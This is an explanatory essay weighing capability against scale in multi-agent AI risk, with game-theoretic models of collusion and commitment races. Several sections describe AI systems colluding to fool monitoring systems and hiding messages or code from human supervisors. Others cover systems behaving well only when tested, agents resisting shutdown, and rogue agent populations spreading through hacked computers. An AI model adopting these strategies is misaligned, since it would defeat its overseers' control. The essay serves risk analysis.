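# Does multi-agent AI risk depend mainly on superhuman capability?

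## What is the disagreement about?

Multi-agent AI risk is the danger that comes from AI systems interacting, rather than from any one system alone. It covers very different cases. Two highly capable negotiating systems, acting for rival governments, might commit to incompatible threats and then have to carry them out. Thousands of simple programs, none able to plan more than one step ahead, might crash a booking system by all sending it requests in the same minute. Researchers disagree about which case is the better guide to serious harm, and so about whether such harm could occur before AI systems outperform people.

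Until recently, there was little evidence bearing on the dispute. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, wrote in a notice titled *New Report* that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* described three prominent incidents within a year involving groups of AI systems. AI systems also interact in far larger numbers than before. *Agents of Chaos* reports 2.6 million registered on Moltbook, a social platform exclusively for them.

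### Agents and how they fail together

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or setting prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, reserves the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that it is not always clear which systems qualify. A multi-agent system is several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to interact. The programs that crash the booking system form one, even if their owners have never heard of each other.

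Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite having the same goal. Agents have the same goal if they win or lose together, as teammates do, but not if each wants a prize for itself. In a small experiment, the researchers trained one language model on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Although each rule was perfectly good on its own, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

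Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that all of them would prefer. The term covers wars and lawsuits, but also everyday problems. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If every assistant did this, diners would be turned away while tables sat empty. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete or act independently. For example, the pricing programs of two rival shops might stop undercutting each other, or an agent assigned to check another agent's work might approve it despite its faults.

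These categories depend on what the agents want, regardless of their ability. Both of the opening cases are conflict. Each negotiator would rather reach a deal than have both threats carried out, and each owner of a booking program would rather have a short wait than a dead server. If one company had owned all the programs, the crash would count as miscoordination. So the classification cannot settle the dispute. Hammond and colleagues also recognise harms that come from agents' incompetence or weak security rather than their goals. They treat these under a separate list of seven risk factors, which includes network effects, destabilising feedback, and problems of commitment and trust.

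### The two views

According to the capability view, serious multi-agent risk depends mainly on highly capable, strategic agents. Strategic ability is skill at predicting how others will respond and choosing actions accordingly. The strong version of this view is that weaker agents, however many, cause only problems that ordinary engineering can contain. The moderate version is that weaker agents can do real damage together, but the worst outcomes require agents that can plan against their overseers or each other. Anderson is close to the moderate version on one point. He thinks many agents going wrong at once from a common cause is less risky than a group of agents scheming together, though he also thinks AI companies still underestimate the risk from common causes.

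The scale view is that the number, speed and connectivity of agents can produce serious risk even when each agent is weak. Connectivity is how many other agents an agent can affect, directly or through a shared environment. Hammond and colleagues expect all three to grow as AI systems replace people in networks, because software is easy to copy, acts fast, and can interact with almost anything it encounters. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that many institutions have relied on large-scale action requiring time, money or labour, and that AI can overwhelm them by acting at scale with much less of these.

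The strong form of the scale view holds that large numbers of agents are dangerous in themselves. Davenport (2026) comes close to this in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, which proposes outlawing large swarms, meaning large groups of agents that share information or divide work without a fixed central controller. His reason is that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. This concern about supervision applies regardless of the agents' ability, but it does not establish how much damage less capable agents could do. The moderate form holds that scale multiplies whatever ability the agents have, so they become dangerous at a lower level of ability than tests of a single agent would suggest.

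Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, put the multiplying idea into equations. They imagine a population of agents with goals their makers do not want, which gains members by breaking into computers and loses members to shutdowns and exhausted budgets. Let q be the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ the average number of new agents per existing member after a success, and μ the share of members lost in each round. If the agents work separately, the population grows only when

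κq > μ.

The number of agents, N, has dropped out, because doubling the population doubles gains and losses alike. Only individual ability matters. If the agents pool their efforts, the chance of success becomes p(N), which rises with N, and the condition for growth is

κp(N) > μ.

Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. The joint attempt must then succeed more than one time in five for the group to grow. Fifty agents might succeed too rarely and dwindle, while five hundred identical agents succeed often enough to multiply. Crawley and Tanaka stress that this is a toy model. It favours large groups by assuming that a success brings in new agents in proportion to the group's size and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. The model is also compatible with the capability view, since more capable agents may need a smaller group to reach the threshold.

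### Three meanings of "depends mainly on"

Part of the quarrel is verbal. The claim that multi-agent risk depends mainly on superhuman ability can mean any of the following:

1. Necessity: the harm cannot happen without superhuman ability.
2. Severity: superhuman ability accounts for most of how bad the harm is.
3. Gradient: the risk rises as ability rises.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Necessity can hold without severity. For example, a certain cyberattack might require better hacking than any human can manage, while the number of agents determines whether it reaches one company or a thousand. Necessity can also hold without the gradient. Perhaps only very capable agents can make a truly binding threat, but even more capable agents could read each other's code, a possibility that Hammond and colleagues discuss, and so foresee the conflict and avoid it.

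A more familiar position is that superhuman capability makes multi-agent risk more severe but is not necessary for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows why severity and necessity need to be separated. An AI system can hold a consequential role without outperforming people at everything, and agents that share a model can all make the same error. But it does not follow that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. That claim would need a credible path to a specific permanent outcome, taking into account safeguards and the chance of recovery. A server crash caused by simple programs shows that superhuman capability is not necessary for server crashes, but not that it is unnecessary for larger harms.

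The gradient claim is the weakest of the three and the easiest to combine with a belief in scale. In 2026, agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Afterwards, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer, warned that another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could put agents on a path towards takeover. She also expected extremely rapid gains in capability. Capability is one of several factors in her forecast, which does not depend on a threshold at the human level.

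Another problem with the severity claim is that ability and numbers may multiply each other's effects. If they do, asking which accounts for most of the harm is like asking whether a field's area comes mostly from its length or its width. We can only ask how much difference each makes over a stated range.

### Superhuman at what?

"Superhuman" means better than the best people at a particular skill, so the term means little unless the skill is named. By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in its attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In security, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays an account from Bloomberg's sources that the models did in hours what would have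 taken a human hacker weeks.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested coordination between language models with a game for two players who cannot confer beforehand. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob has to guess which, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can instead drop out for a score of one point or less. The light is useless without an agreed code, because Bob's guess at its meaning is right half the time and the average score is zero. Alice should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

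The leading models often did not remove the wall. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, chose "on" for cat even after working out that neither code was more natural than the other. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. With this information, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise switched on the light regardless of the animal, which gave its copy no information. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two models with high failure rates in this game, did badly on seven of the nine games in the set. Some smaller models found the right answer, and the results for newer large models are mixed.

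Agents can fail to coordinate even when they can talk to each other, as they usually can in the world. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), some tasks required agents to pick a shared target, tell each other what they intended and act at the same moment, and the overall score of language-model teams stayed near 6% at every level of difficulty. They did better at handovers, where one agent starts a job and another finishes it later, so coordination may be more than one skill. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that such agents are consistently weak at coordination, including some that score well on rationality and judgement.

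A group of AI agents could break into computers faster than any expert and still be unable to agree on what a light bulb signals. Similarly, great mathematical skill is no evidence that an agent can predict how a rival will respond to a threat. Anyone who argues that the risk depends mainly on superhuman capability therefore has to say which skill the danger requires.

### What more ability should change

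Hammond and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They write that many of the risks they describe also apply to simpler systems, but that the effects are most severe with increasingly autonomous and powerful agents. They therefore accept the severity claim above and reject the necessity claim. However, they say this to explain why they focus on such agents, and they do not measure how severity changes with ability.

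They expect greater capability to affect each kind of failure differently. Miscoordination should ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. If all the agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. The light-bulb results suggest that this improvement is not yet reliable, at least where agents cannot confer. Conflict and collusion may get worse with capability, because they arise when what the agents want clashes with what would be good for everyone, and greater skill can help agents pursue their own aims at others' expense. For example, a bargainer that gains by hiding how little it would accept will still gain by hiding it after becoming more capable.

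The prediction about conflict is tentative. Hammond and colleagues allow that capable systems could also mediate disputes, monitor agreements and find compromises that people miss, but they compare such systems to adults, who can stop children fighting and still fight among themselves. Agents need much the same skills to collude as they need to avoid miscoordination. Anderson sees this as a hard trade-off for companies that train agents to work in teams.

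### Varying one thing at a time

To tell the views apart, researchers need to vary ability and scale separately. In the first comparison, a stronger model replaces a weaker one while the number of agents, their speed, their connections and their task stay the same. In the second, the model stays the same while the group grows, speeds up or becomes more densely connected. If a given harm never appears below some level of ability, however large the group, that supports the necessity claim for that harm. If it appears among weak agents once there are enough of them, the claim is false for that harm. The comparison should also include a run with a single agent, because Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that one system could pose in essentially the same way.

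*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) includes a small example of the second comparison. The experimenters doubled a group from 10 agents to 20 and kept the other settings the same. Most models finished more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%. Ability cannot explain either drop, because the model stayed the same in each case, but it may help explain why o3-mini's drop was so much larger. The only loss in this experiment was wasted effort. Outside the laboratory, the effects of number and ability are usually harder to separate, because companies have been deploying more agents and more capable ones at the same time.

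## Why might only highly capable agents be dangerous together?

The case for the capability view comes mostly from people who write about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual skill, including planning, persuasion and programming. Its best-known source is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. The case comes to roughly this:

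1. Lasting harm requires agents to act jointly against human interests.
2. To act jointly, agents must be able to predict and trust one another.
3. Their joint action must also survive human attempts to stop it.
4. Only very capable agents can manage both.

The four premises entail that only very capable agents can do lasting harm together, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Premise 4 is harder to refute than it looks, because it concerns agents that can do both things. Very simple programs that trusted one another perfectly would not refute it if people could always switch them off.

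### Six abilities

The argument relies on six abilities:

- Modelling other minds lets an agent work out what another will do without asking it. Under close supervision, this may be the only way for two agents to agree on anything.
- Long-range planning lets an agent pass up a reward now, such as one for reporting a fellow agent, for a share of something much larger later.
- Verifying another agent's intentions separates a real ally from one that is pretending. Without verification, a promise to share the spoils is worth very little.
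- Credible commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a deal in a way that others can see. (It can also set off a race to commit first, which is a separate danger.)
- Concealment keeps the arrangement from the people in charge. Yudkowsky points out that a system aware of its situation can hide how clever it is, and even that it is aware.
- Resistance to correction keeps the arrangement going after people find out. An agent with almost any goal will do worse at it if someone shuts it down. Yudkowsky adds that much of the reasoning that leads an agent to resist may appear only at high levels of intelligence.

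Concealment and resistance to correction support premise 3, planning supports both premises 2 and 3, and the other three abilities support premise 2. These six abilities may not develop together.

### Why superintelligences might leave people out

Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that they cooperate with each other and not with people, even if they don't dislike people. To take part in this cooperation, a party must be able to reason reliably about the others' code, and people cannot do that with a superintelligence's code.

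Yudkowsky argues against the hope of keeping AI systems in check by playing them off against each other. In his example, one system secretly wants as many staples as possible and designs microscopic machines. People have told a second system, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the designs for danger. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the designs, whatever that checker wants. A checker that can verify the commitment has a reason to approve them, but Yudkowsky says agents of human-level intelligence could not verify it. In a version with less exotic reasoning, the designer hides in its blueprints the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two systems. A superhuman checker can see what the code will do, but the human supervisors cannot.

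The superhuman skill in this argument is specifically the ability to read another system's design well enough to know that it will keep a promise. People make deals without that skill, but they rely on courts, reputations and the prospect of future business. Two systems plotting against their supervisors could not ask a court to enforce their deal.

The essay *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* gives the fullest account of how misaligned AGIs, whose goals conflict with what people want, might form an alliance, and it describes three routes. Superintelligences might reason so well that they all reason alike, and each could predict the others by examining itself. They might learn to write down their goals exactly and agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of those goals. Or they might hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

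The reasoning-alike route is the most doubtful of the three. Two systems can agree on every fact and still be tempted to cheat each other because they want different things. According to the essay, a system inclined to cheat would realise that all the others had reached the same conclusion, and that cooperating leaves everyone better off. This assumes that a system may treat its own choice as settling what the others choose. Philosophers dispute this assumption even for exact copies, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that they have discussed merely similar agents only in informal terms.

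The essay then argues that none of this is necessary, and that the strong ally against the weak because they can negotiate with each other faster. Rival colonial powers often hated each other more than they hated the people whose land they wanted, and still cooperated in taking it. A clever tribal leader might try to play two powers against each other, but they met far more often with each other than with the tribe, and understood each other far better. They could discuss every offer the leader made, use it as a bargaining chip and outbid it before the next meeting with the tribe.

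This argument is more plausible, but it also weakens the capability view somewhat. The colonists had no superhuman insight into one another. Their advantage in bargaining came from speed and connections, the features that the scale view emphasises. They also had the weapons to overcome resistance, so the analogy doesn't undermine premise 3. But it suggests that agents might meet premise 2 well before they can read each other's minds.

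In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a world with several superintelligences could still end in a singleton. His earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. This could happen through a further technological leap that gives one system a decisive advantage over the rest, or through a treaty, which could prevent wars and arms races.

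Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might solve coordination problems that many independent powers could not. So he does not treat agreement among superintelligences as a danger in itself. The danger depends on whether the agreement protects people, and Yudkowsky is pessimistic because people would have no part in negotiating it. The technological leap requires no agreement, because one system wins outright, and the risk becomes that of a single powerful AI.

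### Is there safety in numbers?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one. If each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values and one ends up in control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive instead, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people might also form coalitions with some of the others, as small states do.

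The expected share of friendly systems is 10% whether there is one system or many. Having many makes it fairly certain that a minority will be friendly, rather than leaving everything to one gamble. That is an improvement only if a friendly minority can protect people, which Yudkowsky denies. The calculation also assumes that each system turns out friendly or unfriendly independently of the others. If they all descend from one model, a flaw in that model could affect all of them, and a large population would be no safer than a single system.

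Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether several systems would survive in the first place. Let A be the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack, D the time the next one needs to prepare a defence, and L the time by which it lags behind. The leader eliminates its rival if

A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days, and the rival starts 15 days after the leader and needs 3 days to build a defence, the rival is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the rival starts 60 days after the leader and an attack takes 6, the leader strikes before the rival has started. Greater ability may shorten both attack and defence, and the size of the lead matters as much as the level of ability, so the model does not imply that more capable systems are more likely to eliminate each other.

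Economics offers another reason for hope. A ruler whose subjects can move to a rival's territory has reason to take less from them, and a ruler who expects a share of all future output has reason to let it grow. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this sort of reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth. In its simple model, the superintelligence stops short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. However, the argument from competition fails if the rulers agree to divide the subjects between them, because they then no longer need to treat their subjects well to keep them.

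Everything therefore turns on whether collusion is as natural as Yudkowsky thinks. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that it is not, and restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, even for superintelligent systems:

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
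|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | there are few | there are many |
| Effect of a defector | the plot can go ahead without everyone | one defector ruins it |
| Similarity | they share a history and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | any two can talk | information flows through a few fixed channels |
| Decisions | they meet repeatedly and see what others did | each decision is a one-off and hard to observe |
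| Knowledge | all of them know the situation | they lack shared knowledge of it |

Intelligence is not among the conditions in the table. Drexler thinks that designers control these conditions and already have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. A company that wants reliable answers will ask several different systems, have others look for mistakes, and give each only the information it needs. He would also divide large tasks, with competing models proposing plans, people choosing among them with the help of AI critics, and specialised agents carrying out the steps while other systems monitor them.

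Adding more agents makes collusion harder when the agents differ, but may make no difference when they are alike. Suppose a plot fails if any system reports it, and each system has a 95% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 36% for twenty systems and less than 1% for a hundred. If they are copies of one model looking at the same evidence, they may all make the same decision, in which case the chance stays near 95% however many there are.

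Conflicting goals don't reliably stop AI systems from cooperating. Two systems with different goals both gain from a deal that saves them from shutdown, even if they later settle everything else by chance. They have nothing to trade only if every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, and nobody knows how to train two systems to be that opposed.

Drexler's argument is also strongest for systems that answer single questions and keep no memory of earlier ones. Agents that work for days, share files and message each other belong mostly in the left-hand column. Still, he needs only one workable arrangement in which collusion fails, whereas anyone who calls collusion inevitable has to rule out all of them. His argument shows that high capability is not enough to guarantee joint action, but it does not show that companies will adopt such an arrangement.

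### Trust between simple programs

Whether high capability is even needed for joint action is a separate question, and game theory has a surprisingly clear answer for one case. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use it to model AI systems that are supposed to report on each other. Here "cooperate" means keeping quiet about the other's misconduct, so mutual cooperation is collusion. With their payoffs, the game looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

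| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting instead of 2. If the other defects, a player gets 0 by defecting instead of −1. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and if they play only once, both get 0 when they could each have had 2 by cooperating.

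In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program instead of picking an action, and each program can read the other's text before acting. For example, a program might cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces the idea back to 1984, but Tennenholtz built a general theory around it.

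If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program in the hope of getting 3, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects. The player who switched then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so cooperation is stable.

The program does this only by comparing two pieces of text, without planning or modeling other minds. Verification and commitment, which looked like the most demanding abilities on the list, come from the setting, because the code is readable and a computer runs exactly what each player submitted. Tennenholtz also proves that, in any game of this kind with any number of players, programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.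 If one player deviates, the other programs detect the change and punish it.

Joint action still requires the players to settle on the cooperative program's text in advance, because it is also stable for both to submit a program that always defects. Sharing the same underlying code may not solve this problem for copies of one AI model, since their instructions and memories may differ and a copy also has to work out what the match implies. In the signalling game described earlier, telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made it play worse.

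Premise 2 can therefore be true and still require much less than supporters of the capability view suppose. Agents with almost no intelligence can predict and trust one another if their code is readable and runs on a trustworthy machine. This does not settle whether people could stop them.

### What ability adds when the programs differ

The matching trick, in which programs cooperate only if their code is identical, is brittle. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Independently built agents would almost never have identical code, so they need to judge each other by behaviour.

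*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that this can still be simple. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies what that program does against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from running each other forever. If it is 5%, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 3 one time in twenty and 0 the rest of the time, an average of 0.15, while a program that always cooperates gets 2. Running an opponent requires access to it and computing time, but no insight into how it works.

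A more demanding method is to prove what the other program will do. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit the program. The program also cooperates with its own copy, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, which states that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of P, the program will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. This reasoning can be carried out within the proof system, so P is provable, and both copies cooperate as long as their limit on proof length is high enough.

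Ability starts to matter here because it is hard to prove how even simple programs will behave. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as computationally impractical, so they proved how the programs would behave without running them. Checking the theory took about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, most of it written by AI agents, even though the programs are only a few lines long. Nobody can yet prove comparable things about a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people do not know how to interpret. An agent that could do so would have the skill that Yudkowsky's checker needs.

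However, agents may not need certainty about their opponents to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also gave programs partial information about their opponents, and varied how much of the uncertainty it removed. Each program estimated how likely it was to be facing each of eight programs, and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. When the required probability was 80% and the information concerned behaviour, full cooperation was impossible with 47% of the uncertainty removed. At 48%, it became stable, and every simulated population evolved towards it. Lowering the required probability to 50% reduced the threshold to 14%, while programs that required certainty needed complete information.

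The exact figures come from eight toy programs, and the switch is less sharp under different assumptions about some unresolved proofs. But a sharp threshold would matter to both views. A modest improvement in agents' ability to read one another could take a group from no collusion to complete collusion. Giving the same agents access to each other's instructions and logs could have the same effect without making them more capable.

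Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give the example of a system that recognises when it is being tested, behaves well, and acts differently elsewhere. This skill would help an agent deceive its supervisors, but it would also give other agents a reason not to trust it. Whether greater ability makes collusion more likely therefore depends on whether agents get better at seeing through each other faster than they get better at hiding.

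### Harm without a joint plan

Premise 1 is false as stated, because accidents need no joint intent. The booking programs that crash a server in the same minute are not acting together against anyone, and they do not need to predict or trust each other. The premise rules out such accidents by assumption, though how large and lasting they could become is a separate question.

Highly capable agents could also be dangerous without colluding. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main worry about a world of several superintelligences is persistent conflict, in which people become something like civilian casualties. Such conflict could do lasting harm even if many of the systems were on humanity's side. It would happen because the agents had failed to cooperate, and better collusion between them might even prevent it.

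One can defend the premise by limiting it to takeover, in which several agents deliberately and permanently remove human control. Yudkowsky has this outcome in mind, and it is much more plausible that takeover would require joint action. But the narrower argument leaves open whether less capable agents could do lasting damage by accident or by fighting one another.

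## Do commitment races need superhuman agents?

Credible commitments help agents cooperate, but they can also lead agents into fights that none of them wants. A commitment race is a contest in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. Two teenagers playing chicken in cars can face the same basic problem, because each gains by committing first not to swerve, and they crash if both commit. Most writing on commitment races imagines superintelligences reasoning about each other's reasoning, which can make the problem seem to depend on superhuman capability.

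### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

It is better to go straight if the other driver is going to swerve, and better to swerve if the other is going to go straight. When neither knows what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Let p be the chance that the other driver goes straight. Swerving then pays −p on average, and going straight pays (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. A driver will choose at random only if the two are equal:

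−p = 1 − 11p, so p = 0.1.

Each driver goes straight one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. Each loses 0.1 on average, but neither would lose anything if both always swerved.

Agents take fewer risks when a crash would be worse, which limits the damage. If the payoff from a crash is −C instead of −10, the same calculation gives p = 1/C, and the chance of a crash is 1/C². A crash that is ten times as bad is therefore a hundredth as likely.

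Commitment can remove this protection. Suppose one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it go. The second driver now loses 1 by swerving or 10 by going straight, so it swerves, and the first driver wins. But if both throw out their wheels before either looks, they crash for certain, however terrible the crash is.

Whether a driver gains by throwing out the steering wheel depends on the chance, r, that the other driver does the same without looking. Committing yields 1 − 11r on average. Waiting yields −1 if the other driver commits and −0.1, the average result of the ordinary game, if neither does. With these payoffs, committing is better when r is below about 11%. If both drivers commit blindly 11% of the time, neither can gain by changing, and they crash about 2% of the time, roughly twice as often as before. That is worse, but not catastrophic. If each driver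 wrongly puts the other's chance of committing at 5%, however, both commit and are certain to crash. The worst outcome comes from misjudging the other driver, which does not take much intelligence.

### Why learning more can hurt

The best-known account of the danger for AI is Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). It concerns consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than philosophers usually do. His consequentialists choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone has maliciously made the alternatives worse.

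Kokotajlo argues that consequentialist agents are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and they will give in to a credible threat whenever doing so leaves them better off from then on. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, since giving in once can invite more threats. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can dictate terms to whoever commits later.

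Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, whether by seeing it or by working it out, even if the other agent committed earlier by the clock. A driver who shuts his eyes before the other driver throws his steering wheel out of the window can't be intimidated by it. Information is normally harmless to a decision-maker, who can ignore it, but a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense can't ignore a threat it knows about, and other agents can exploit that. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought very hard, although all of them would do better if everyone thought for longer.

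The commitments need not be greedy to cause a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

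Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy, B has no use for more than 50, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to fighting unless it gets 67, and B unless it gets 50, they go to war even though each wanted only what it considered fair.

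Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone to commitment races than people are. A person can rarely make a lifelong vow on a whim and be sure of keeping it, but an AI system might do so by altering its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet others who would punish them for looking weak. He does not say that disaster is the default outcome, and he describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

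### Would wiser agents stay out of the race?

The most confident reply is a 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). It argues that agents don't have to hurry, because they face only two deadlines and neither is urgent. According to the post, an agent can keep thinking until it either simulates the others and reads their commitments, or uses so much computing power on its decision that they can no longer simulate it. The post adds that thought experiments in which a hasty agent wins tend to feature agents so simple that they resemble rocks.

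This argument may hold for two superintelligences with time to study each other. It is less reassuring about simpler agents, because even a very simple agent wins a game of chicken if it cannot swerve and its opponent can see that.

Another reply is that a wise agent would make only fair demands, and would reject unfair ones just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two agents are splitting $10 and one demands $8. If the other accepts 62% of the time, the demand earns $4.96 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair demand, so an agent that knows this has no reason to demand more than half.

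In the 2023 essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni objects that the policy works only if the other agent adjusts to it. The fair agent has refused to let the other's demands influence its own, because it doesn't want to be a pushover. The greedy agent may have refused for the same reason. If so, it will keep demanding $8, and the two will fight 38% of the time.

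DiGiovanni separates two kinds of problem that people often call cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on the better outcome, and they can reach it by using programs that can be read by the other player and that cooperate conditionally. In chicken, the players want different good outcomes, so each is an obstacle to the other. More ability helps with the prisoner's dilemma because it gives agents better tools for a fixed task. It may not help with chicken if the other player has improved equally.

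Capable agents could still avoid the conflict if they all bargained the same way, but DiGiovanni doubts they would. Agents may face high-stakes decisions long before they reach their peak capability. Two agents can also accept the same theory of rational choice but model a particular dispute differently. And whether a bargaining habit succeeds depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different histories may learn different habits.

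A more technical hope is that updateless agents could avoid commitment races. An updateless agent chooses a policy for every situation it might face, using its beliefs from before it learned the facts, and keeps to that policy afterwards. For example, it might decide in advance to ignore all threats, and then ignore one even when giving in would do it less harm. Learning of a threat no longer harms it, since anyone who can predict its response has no reason to make the threat. It also has less need to rush into a crude promise, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have promised.

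DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent ill-considered commitments, such as one made without thinking of an obvious compromise. But when two updateless agents meet, neither lets the other's demand affect its own, so they are again playing chicken, with both choosing at once. Each will go straight if its earlier beliefs implied that the other would probably swerve. Those beliefs may have been wrong, and the two agents may not have started with the same ones. Kokotajlo likewise compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, which agents have a reason to do as early as they can.

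Neither writer thinks war between intelligent agents is likely to be the norm. DiGiovanni expects them to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects mainly to treating the question as settled. Kokotajlo considers the objection that any system foolish enough to fall into a commitment race would be too foolish to hurt anyone, and he hopes this is true but would rather not rely on it.

People could also make the mistake on the machines' behalf. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%. Each could have promised to back down if the other had already committed, but a rival that knew about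 this promise could exploit it by demanding more.

The organisation also worries that developers will adopt a sensible-looking rule, such as forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval, and thereby rule out a peaceful arrangement that nobody has thought of. It reports, from informal experience, that the models of early 2026 were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about such arrangements, even when given a lot of background material.

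The dispute is about whether highly capable agents would stay out of commitment races, and no one in it shows that agents need superhuman ability to enter one. If highly capable agents are wise enough to stay out, the risk may be greatest among moderately capable agents, which can see the advantage of committing first but not the reasons to wait. Risk would then rise and later fall as ability increases, contrary to the gradient claim.

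### Padding the cars

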